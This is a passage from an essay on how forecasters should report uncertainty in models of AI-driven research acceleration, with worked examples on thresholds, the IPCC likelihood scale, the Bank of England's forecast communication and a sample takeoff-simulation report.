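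Forecasters can do the same when a choice about the data changes the answer a lot and they can't defend one option over the others. They should publish the result under each option, then say what they believe and what other evidence they used. METR could also have attached a probability to its conclusion, so that someone could score it later.

### A threshold for the evidence

When an input is too uncertain to justify a distribution, a modeller can report how large it would have to be. Cunningham and colleagues do this for self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that AI speeds up its own progress without any growth in human labour, compute or other outside inputs. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. In simplified notation, their condition is

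$$r \times u \times 6.5 > 1$$

where $r$ is the returns to research and $u$ is the proportional rise in research effort from one more point on the index. The 6.5 converts software efficiency into capability, and implies that each doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points. They set $r$ to 1, because software efficiency and research effort both seem to have tripled each year. Acceleration then requires $u$ to exceed $1/6.5$, or about 15% more research effort per point.

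Cunningham and colleagues had almost no direct evidence about $u$, so they made a rough comparison. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when the benefit of AI to engineers was not clearly above zero. Anthropic's staff later reported that Claude made them four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold gain is 9% per point, which is below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but they also expect the gain per point to be rising, so an average over two years may understate the current value.

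Readers can test the conclusion because the threshold and the inputs behind it are stated. Published estimates of how fast software efficiency grows vary a lot. The table shows what happens to the threshold if research effort still triples each year.

| Yearly gain in software efficiency | $r$ | Threshold for $u$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3 times | 1.00 | 15% |
| 3.5 times | 1.14 | 13% |
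| 10 times | 2.10 | 7% |

With the highest estimate, a gain of 9% per point would be enough for self-sustaining acceleration, so concluding that we are below the threshold requires rejecting either that estimate or the fourfold productivity gain. We have good reason to doubt the productivity figure. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and even a twofold gain is only 4% per point, below every threshold in the table. Research effort may also be growing faster than threefold now, which would lower $r$ and raise the threshold.

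A threshold, like a band, holds only if the equations are correct, and Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that theirs may be wrong. But readers are unlikely to mistake a threshold such as "15% per point" for the probability of an intelligence explosion.

### The dispute over false precision

A report that lists every input and range can look more authoritative than its evidence justifies. A critic said this of Forethought's software-only simulation, by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden. One of its inputs included a guess that fundamental improvements to the brain's learning algorithm could be worth a factor of 3 to 30. The critic asked why the factor could not be 300 or 3 million, since the known physical limits hardly constrain it.

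Davidson replied that the model itself is four lines of code, and that the paper was long because it estimated each input in several ways. He said that since he was giving ranges for the inputs anyway, a simulation added little complexity and showed how wide a range of outcomes they implied. He agreed that the critic had found an especially ungrounded guess, and that his real uncertainty about the limits of software was far wider than the range in the simulation.

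The critic worried mainly that few readers would spend hours on the paper, and that most would see a formal model and the phrase "exactly how big" and assume there was strong evidence about the size of an intelligence explosion. Davidson removed "exactly" and agreed to add warnings about guesswork. An earlier draft had contained more warnings, but reviewers had found them excessive. Another commenter argued that an informal guess might be better, because a calculation is only as accurate as its worst input. Davidson answered that without the simulation, he would have understood his own assumptions less well and nobody else could have tried theirs.

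A mistake in the paper shows that each side is partly right. The paper gave the total of its upper estimates for improvements beyond human learning as 12 factors of ten, which Davidson reduced to 10 to avoid double counting. A reader added up the estimates and got 14. Davidson then reran the simulation with 16, to allow for some individual estimates also being too low. The probability of fitting three years of progress into one hardly changed, but the probability of fitting ten years into one rose from roughly 15% to roughly 25%, and the probability of fitting fifteen years into four months rose from about zero to about 10%.

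A stranger could find the error because the numbers were published, and Davidson could measure its effect because he had the code. Neither would have been possible with an informal guess. But the critic was right about the most dramatic outcomes, whose probability depends heavily on an input nobody can estimate well. A report should therefore state which of its results still hold after a large change in the weakest input. Rounding also helps. Forethought gave its main results to one significant figure, which is about as much precision as the inputs can support.

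### From a share of draws to a chance

A share of draws, such as Tadepalli's 49%, is a modeller's own probability only if the equations, fixed conditions and input distributions fairly summarise what she believes. One test is whether she would bet at those odds.

If she only partly trusts the model, she can write

$$P = w\,q + (1-w)\,v$$

Here $q$ is the share of draws in which the event happens, $w$ is her probability that the model is good enough to rely on, and $v$ is the chance she would give the event if the model isn't good enough. With $q$ at 49%, $w$ at 60% and $v$ at 20%, her forecast is 37%. If she has no idea about $v$, the forecast could be anywhere from 29% to 69%. "Good enough to rely on" is vague, and two people could choose very different values for $w$ and $v$, but the formula is still useful because they have to state where they disagree when they use it.

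An all-things-considered forecast is a probability that takes account of everything the forecaster knows, including doubts about the model. People can give one without any model. In August 2025, for example, METR asked experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) whether growth in effective compute would become three times as fast by 2029. The median expert gave it a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. A forecaster who has both a model's result and an overall forecast should publish both, as Lifland did for the speed of takeoff. The gap between them shows how much she adjusted the model's result.

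#### Likelihood and confidence

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, formally separates a probability from the quality of the evidence behind it. Its rules are in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010). Likelihood is the probability of an outcome. It has seven standard terms, so "very likely" means 90 to 100% and "about as likely as not" means 33 to 66%. Confidence is not a probability but a description of how good the evidence is and how well it agrees, on a five-step scale from "very low" to "very high".

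Under the rules, authors should give the likelihood of an event only if their confidence is high or very high. When evidence is limited and agreement is low, they should say that instead. On the likelihood scale, 49% is "about as likely as not", but authors may not use that phrase to express a lack of knowledge. Someone who says 49% after studying thousands of similar cases can use it, but someone who says 49% because she has no idea should not.

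Mastrandrea and colleagues also ask authors to judge a condition and its consequence separately, which suits the feedback law. If AI does all the research, $r$ stays above 1 and nothing else limits progress, then it is close to certain that progress accelerates, because this follows from the equation. Whether $r$ is above 1 is a separate finding, with limited evidence and low agreement. For a quantity that could go either way, they ask authors to describe what would produce each result. For language models, $r$ depends largely on whether a shortage of compute for experiments holds researchers back.

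Applied strictly, these rules would keep most takeoff probabilities from being published. But the guidance also encourages authors to report unlikely outcomes with severe consequences, because people managing risks need that information. A sensible compromise is to publish the share of draws and state the quality of the evidence next to it. Numbers are also safer than verbal terms, because there is evidence that readers interpret the terms differently depending on how bad the outcome would be. Numbers are still subject to framing effects, however. People react more strongly to a 10% chance of dying than to a 90% chance of surviving, so the guidance suggests giving both. For a takeoff simulation, this means reporting the share of runs that explode and the share that don't.

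### What readers make of stated uncertainty

The Bank of England has long published bands in its quarterly reports, using fan charts that showed the most likely path for inflation and growth within a range of probabilities. In July 2023, the Bank asked Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, to lead an independent review of its forecasting. The Bank of England's *Forecasting for Monetary Policy making and communication* (2024) presents his twelve recommendations, all of which the Bank accepted. MNI's *Bernanke Review Tells BOE To Shift To Scenario Analysis* reports that he wanted the Bank to eliminate the fan charts, which he said had "weak conceptual foundations" and got little attention from the public.

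Bernanke recommended that the Bank of England publish more scenarios. City AM's *Bank of England commits to ‘once in a generation’ reform* quotes his argument that scenarios would show the public the reasons for policy choices, the risks to the forecast and how well the Bank's plans would hold up if the economy turned out differently. He also wanted the Bank to give less prominence to its central forecast.

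According to *Forecasting for monetary policy* (2025), the Bank's inflation forecasts were accurate compared with common benchmarks, despite large errors in recent years. So a forecaster can be reasonably accurate and still publish a chart that few people use. Bernanke's recommendation is expert opinion, though, not the result of an experiment on readers.

Experiments have tested simpler statements of uncertainty. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, tested the common fear that admitting uncertainty makes the public lose trust. They ran five experiments, one of them on the BBC News website, with 5,780 participants in total, and varied how they showed the uncertainty around a headline figure. According to the Nuffield Foundation's *Uncertainty about facts can be reported without damaging public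 trust in news*, the best results came from calling the figure an estimate and giving its numerical range. AI Impacts' *Paper Summary* reports that readers became less confident in the number, as they should, but did not lose trust in its source.

These results may not carry over fully to AI forecasts, because an estimate of a current statistic has a much firmer basis and a much narrower range than a simulated takeoff. The same research group considered it unclear how far the earlier findings applied to the COVID-19 pandemic, and began an international study with 10,519 participants to find out (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2021, *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics on public trust*). Still, given the 2020 experiments, forecasters have little reason to leave out a range to protect their credibility.

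The two bodies of evidence favour different formats, but a report can use both. A number with a range works for the uncertainty the model covers. A few named scenarios with separate results are easier to understand than a wider fan when the uncertainty is about the model's form or fixed conditions.

### A poor report and a better one

Suppose a modeller publishes this summary of a takeoff simulation:

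> We simulated 100,000 takeoffs. AI progress becomes ten times faster 15.6 months after AI takes over AI research (90% confidence interval 4.9 to 158.7 months).

She drew $r$ from the computer vision interval, ran the feedback law and dropped the 26% of runs that never reach a tenfold speed-up. Over all the runs, the median is about 25 months. Her range is not a confidence interval for the date, and it has no room for "never". A better report of the same simulation could read as follows:

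> Suppose AI does all AI research, and no shortage of compute or data slows it down. In 64% of the runs, software then improves ten times as fast as it does today within five years. Another 10% of the runs take longer, and 26% never get there. The median over all runs is about two years. A quarter of the runs reach the mark within 11 months. These percentages are shares of runs, not probabilities, and they say nothing about when AI will take over the research.
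>
> The inputs were:

| Input | Value | Source | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns to research, $r$ | 90% between 0.73 and 2.09, log-normal | Estimated for computer vision, using a prior; shape assumed | Counts papers, not compute |
| Difficulty exponent, $\beta$ | 1.01 in every run | Average of estimates for three fields | The data hardly constrain it |
| Starting growth of software quality | 15.4% a month in every run | Taken from an earlier takeoff model | Could differ once AI does the research |
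| Share of research done by AI | 100% from the start | Scenario assumption | Ignores gradual automation |

> Only $r$ varies between runs, so the simulation needs no assumption about dependence. The other exponent is $\lambda = r\beta$. The next table gives the share of runs that reach a tenfold speed-up within five years, for three estimates of $r$ and two forms of the model. In the second form, $r$ falls steadily to zero as software improves by 11 factors of ten.

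| Estimate of $r$ | $r$ stays constant | $r$ falls to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 64% | 26% |
| Language models | 94% | 72% |
| Language models, corrected for scarce compute | 4% | Under 1% |

> The choice of evidence for $r$ matters most, followed by whether software is approaching a limit. Halving both exponents would lower the 64% to 54%. The evidence on $r$ is limited and researchers disagree about it. The author's forecast for a tenfold speed-up within five years of full automation is 30%. This is a judgement based on all six results and on doubts about the model, not a calculation. The code and the draws are public. Readers can check the constant-$r$ column by hand, because a run takes $5.8/(r-1)$ months if $r$ is above 1 and otherwise never reaches the mark.
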